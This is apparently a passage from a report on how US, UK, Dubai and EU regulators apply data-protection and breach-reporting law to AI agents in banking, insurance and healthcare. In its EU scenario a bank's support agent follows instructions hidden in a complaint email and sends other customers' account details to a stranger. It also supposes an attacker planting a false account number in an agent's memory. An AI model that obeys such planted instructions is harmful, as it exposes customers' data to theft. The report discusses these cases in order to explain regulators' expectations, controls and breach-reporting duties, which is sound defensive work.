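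The agencies' argument is strong where no settled standard exists, such as when agents from different companies pass authority to one another. It is weaker for basic controls, because NIST says firms can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens with existing standards, so they have no reason to wait for new ones.

An insurer would break the agencies' rule on sensitive tasks even if it gave its claims agent one record at a time, checked each request against an open claim and had a person approve large payments. With these safeguards, it would still have a good case for using the agent, because a two-hour break-in would expose the records of about 100 patients. If its systems can only give the agent a standing credential for all 2,000,000 records, the insurer should follow the rule and deny the agent access.

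## What financial and health regulators expect of firms that use agents

The six agencies' advice is voluntary for insurers, but they must follow the laws on protecting personal data and reporting breaches, whether a clerk, an ordinary program or an AI agent handles the data. Financial regulators have responded to agents mainly by explaining how existing law applies, and most of what they have published creates no new duties.

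A firm needs to know whether a regulator's document is a binding rule, guidance or a discussion paper. Regulators can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets its rules or what its inspectors may ask about, so ignoring it is legal but risky. A discussion paper has no legal force.

### The first AI guide for US bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises large national banks in the United States. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published its first guide to AI for bank examiners. The guide filled a gap left in April, when the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on managing model risk. The OCC had left generative AI and agents out of the new guidance because they were "novel and rapidly evolving".

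The guide's main principle is that controls could be stricter for agents that can do more harm. The OCC suggests classifying an agent by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than how sophisticated the model is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal documents.

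That example works for payments but could mislead a bank about the risk to its data. The support agent in the overdraft example only drafts replies, yet it can read every customer's account. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guide, gives a fuller list of factors, including the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the agent's permissions and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Nobody can undo a leak, so by those measures the support agent belongs in a high-risk group.

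The guide also suggests that a bank may record an agent's purpose before it goes live, along with who or what may start it, which systems it can reach and when a person must step in. Such a record could have drawn attention to ServiceNow's example agent. The guide treats the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, so an examiner could question a bank about an agent with too much access even if nobody had attacked it.

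In the guide, human oversight means that a person either approves an action before it happens or monitors the agent with the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee watching a screen has no practical ability to stop a payment that an agent completes in two seconds, so a bank would have to delay payments or require approval.

The guide has much less on customers' own agents. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions them once, as something a bank's plans for handling failures may cover. For example, a bank might plan for thousands of customers' agents retrying the same failed payment at once.

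None of this is binding. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the guide. But *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such documents, so they will probably assess themselves anyway.

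The binding duties come from older rules. US security standards require banks to have a written programme for protecting customer information and to oversee the suppliers that handle it. Banks must also tell their regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. But that deadline covers incidents that materially disrupt a bank's business, or probably will, so a data leak through an agent might not trigger it if the bank's business continues as normal.

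### Brokers and investment advisers

In its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, the US brokerage regulator FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, take steps that are hard to trace, and disclose sensitive data. It suggests that firms monitor which systems and data an agent uses, decide where a person must be involved, log the agent's actions, and restrict what it can do.

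These suggestions create no new duties, but FINRA's supervision rule binds firms whatever technology they use. A broker that let an agent answer clients unsupervised could break that rule even if no attacker was involved.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's amended Regulation S-P generally gives firms 30 days to notify customers after learning that someone has probably accessed the customers' sensitive information. Larger firms have had to comply since December 2025. OneDigital took much longer to notify its clients, but the breach happened before that date.

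### British regulators' advice

On 19 November 2026 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published two documents. One contains "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk, which are non-binding and not under formal consultation, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch flaws* (2026). The other is draft guidance on cyber security in general, open for comment until 26 February 2027. It only clarifies how existing requirements apply (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*).

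The AI practices seem to be mostly about attackers who use AI, not attacks on a firm's own agents. The regulators warn that advanced AI systems can help attackers exploit a flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months. They want firms to look for weaknesses continuously, starting with systems that outsiders can reach, and to install fixes automatically where feasible. For a bank with agents, this should include the connectors and web interfaces around the model, which can have weaknesses like Lilli's open endpoints.

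The regulators also say human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". Giving an employee five seconds to approve each of an agent's decisions would not meet that standard. Under the practices, boards should seek assurance that controls will work during an incident. An insurer could test this by staging an attack on its own agent and timing how long staff take to cut off the agent's access.

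The FCA addresses agents more directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a page published in late November (FCA, 2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they build an agent or buy it. The FCA expects them to understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls work in real time and under stress. A bank that relied only on its supplier's assurances, as many in the British survey did, would struggle to show that it understands these things.

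The FCA says more about customers' own agents than the OCC, which mentions them only briefly. It asks firms to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how customers can get help when something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and who would be liable for them. These are the right questions, but a bank has to answer them itself, even when a customer has simply given her agent her password.

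The binding UK rules are the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for areas of a firm, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Both remain unchanged after an FCA review of AI in retail finance, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). By late 2026, enough researchers had demonstrated attacks using injected instructions that a British bank would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

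In an earlier review, published in September, the FCA looked at how firms use advanced AI for cyber defence. The safeguards it mentions include limits on a model's permissions, human approval for riskier actions and controls on access to sensitive data (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). These are close to the six agencies' recommendations, and again the FCA made no new rules.

### Dubai's paper on delegated authority

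The paper on frontier and agentic AI from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, has the least legal force of these documents. The DFSA states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy and doesn't signal future requirements. The paper is still useful because it treats an agent's authority as a separate problem from its abilities.

The paper distinguishes between an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. A bank's agent might be capable of writing any database query, have a credential that gives it access to two million accounts, and be meant to look up only the customer who wrote in. An attacker can exploit the gap between the agent's access and its intended authority. Better models increase capability without narrowing that gap, so the paper examines the whole deployed system instead of the model.

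The DFSA also asks whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. The invoice agent that renewed a software subscription within its payment limits would pass a check on its actions but fail one on outcomes. A bank could check outcomes by comparing each day's completed work with the requests that started it.

The paper also covers recovery. When a bank restores its services, it has to be able to trust its identities, data and transaction records, and switching an agent back on does not ensure that. For example, if an attacker planted a false account number in the agent's memory, restoring last night's backup could restore the false number too.

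The paper also warns that defences which protect one firm can add to disruption when many firms use them at once. Suppose 200 banks learn that a shared supplier's tokens have been stolen, and all disconnect the supplier within an hour. Payments that depend on it may then stop everywhere. Banks should still revoke stolen tokens at once, so the better remedy is a manual procedure prepared in advance.

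### Patient records under HIPAA

The binding rules of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, already fit agents fairly well. They apply to hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and to "business associates", the suppliers that handle patient information for them. A company that runs an agent on a hospital's records is normally a business associate and must sign a contract that restricts what it does with the data.

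The HIPAA Security Rule requires technical controls that limit access to people or "software programs" the organisation has authorised, so its existing wording covers AI agents. Organisations must also identify each user uniquely, verify the identity of anyone seeking access, and record and examine activity. These duties are hard to meet when an agent works under a nurse's login.

**Minimum necessary use** is the legal counterpart of least privilege. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the patient information that the purpose requires. A billing agent usually needs the date and type of treatment, so giving it every doctor's notes would be hard to justify. The standard exempts information that health care providers request or receive for treatment. Hospitals should not rely on this exemption for an agent that reads all records in case one is relevant, because internal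 use must still match each role's needs.

If a hospital's agent sends a patient's record to a stranger, HIPAA presumes a breach that requires notice unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually obtained or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. An agent's logs can help with the first three. If a planted instruction caused a lookup but the software blocked the outgoing message, the hospital may be able to show that compromise was unlikely, but not from a log that records only that the agent was running.

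The hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If 500 or more people are affected, it must also notify the US health department within that time. A breach counts as discovered once the hospital knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a hospital can't extend the deadline by never checking its agent's logs.

Encryption can exempt a hospital from giving notice of a breach if the thief gets only unreadable data. This exemption rarely helps when the thief works through an agent, because the agent needs readable records.

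In January 2025 the health department published a proposal to strengthen the Security Rule. It would require multi-factor authentication and encryption with few exceptions, and a written inventory of technology that includes AI software handling patient data. The inventory would be the most useful change for securing agents, especially forgotten ones. Hospitals should check whether a final version has taken effect before treating these measures as law. They have good reason to keep such an inventory anyway, because the existing rule requires them to analyse risks to all their electronic patient data.

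### When an EU bank's agent leaks data

European banks have much less time. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025 and requires banks to report major incidents to their financial supervisor. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, also requires them to report breaches of personal data to a data protection authority. Neither law has an exception for agents. European supervisors have also reminded firms of the growing threat from AI. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models and the Evolving Cyber-Threat Landscape* (2026), a circular from Malta's regulator, the MFSA, refers to duties under DORA. According to Pinsent Masons, the European Central Bank told the EU's biggest banks to submit action plans on AI-related attacks by the end of October 2026.

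Suppose a complaint email contains hidden instructions, and a bank's support agent follows them and sends other customers' account details to a stranger. An analyst finds the messages at 09:00 on Tuesday 12 January 2027 and is already sure that personal data has leaked. The bank classifies the incident as major at 15:00. It then uses all the time it has for each report:

| Deadline | What the bank must do | How the law sets the deadline |
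|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January, 19:00 | Send the first DORA notification | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Friday 15 January, 09:00 | Notify the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the personal data breach |
| Friday 15 January, 19:00 | Send the intermediate DORA report | 72 hours after the first notification |
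| 15 February | Send the final DORA report | One month after the intermediate report |

Banks must submit the first two DORA reports on time even if a deadline falls on a weekend. If a bank needs more than 24 hours to classify an incident, it must report within four hours of classifying it, but it should expect the supervisor to ask why it took so long.

The GDPR requires the bank to notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, which would be hard to argue if a thief has account details. If the risk to customers is high, the bank must also tell them without undue delay. DORA requires a similar notice when a major incident affects customers' financial interests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and raising the threshold for reporting, but the current 72-hour deadline applies unless the proposal becomes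 law.

An incident involving an agent is harder to classify than an ordinary break-in. Under DORA's detailed criteria, successful, malicious and unauthorised access to a bank's systems counts as major if it may lead to data loss. In this case the stranger never logged in, and the agent used only access that the bank had given it. The bank would have only a weak argument that nobody gained unauthorised access, because the stranger used the agent to reach data he had no right to see, but the criteria don't explicitly settle the point. The incident could also qualify as major by affecting critical services and passing two other thresholds, such as serious data loss and costs above €100,000, so a cautious bank would report it.

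To complete these reports, the bank needs to know what happened, how many customers it affected, what data they lost and what caused it. The agent's logs should therefore contain:

- Every record the agent opened, with the time and the request it was working on.
- Every message or file it sent, with the recipient and the customers whose data it contained.
- The outside text it had read before its first wrong action, so that investigators can find the planted instructions.
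- The credential it used and the person or system that started the work.
- Any change to its memory or permissions, which could let the attack continue after the bank thinks it is over.

A bank may have far fewer customers to warn if it can distinguish the accounts an agent opened from those it could reach. If the agent could reach two million accounts, opened 100 and sent out data from 40, the bank can concentrate on those 40 customers, then assess the other 60. Without a record of what the agent opened, it may have to warn all two million. The dispute between McKinsey and CodeWall over Lilli was also about the difference between data that an agent could reach and data that it opened.

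The GDPR lets the bank report estimates first and add information later, so the bank shouldn't wait for a complete count. It needs the logs within hours, but a supplier may hold them, so the contract should give the bank immediate access and set a short deadline for the supplier to report problems. DORA also requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, but the register probably wouldn't include an agent that an employee connected with one click, as happened at Vercel.

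### Do agents need their own rules?

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC's guide, published later, takes a similar view and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, made a related point about cyber security when he said, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules."

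The case against separate rules for agents is strong where existing law regulates results. HIPAA, DORA and the GDPR hold a firm responsible for protecting data whatever software it uses. Separate rules could also become outdated quickly, or a firm might call its product a "workflow" to avoid them.

Bankers reasonably complain about the lack of detail, though. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, objected that the April guidance left them to deal with agents on their own. The OCC's guide has since answered part of this complaint, but it is full of things a bank "may" do, which gives banks little certainty about what is enough. The article also cites a 978% increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but the figure is weak evidence about compromised agents because it covers all kinds of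 lawsuits and probably starts from a very low number.

Existing rules are enough to make firms responsible, but they leave some questions about agents open. Regulators could settle several of these without a new law. European supervisors could state that using injected instructions to obtain data counts as unauthorised access under DORA. The OCC and the FCA could say what proof a bank should require before it lets a customer's agent make a payment. International bodies could help make the answers consistent. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that one such body wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

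A binding minimum standard for agents' logs would also be worth the cost. Firms would have to store and protect more data, but without such logs neither the firm nor its regulator can establish whose records an attacker took.

### Penalties so far

No widely reported enforcement case has yet concerned a compromised AI agent, but penalties for older kinds of breach suggest how regulators might respond to one. In 2019 an intruder used a confused deputy attack, with no AI involved, to copy data on about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank. The intruder exploited a badly configured firewall to obtain the firewall's own cloud credentials. The OCC fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud.

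Health regulators have also penalised poor monitoring. Montefiore Medical Center, a New York hospital system, paid $4.75 million in 2024 to settle a case in which an employee had stolen and sold the data of 12,517 patients. The health department found that Montefiore had failed to analyse the risks to patient data or monitor activity in its systems. A hospital that gave an agent access to every record and never reviewed which records it looked up could face the same two charges.
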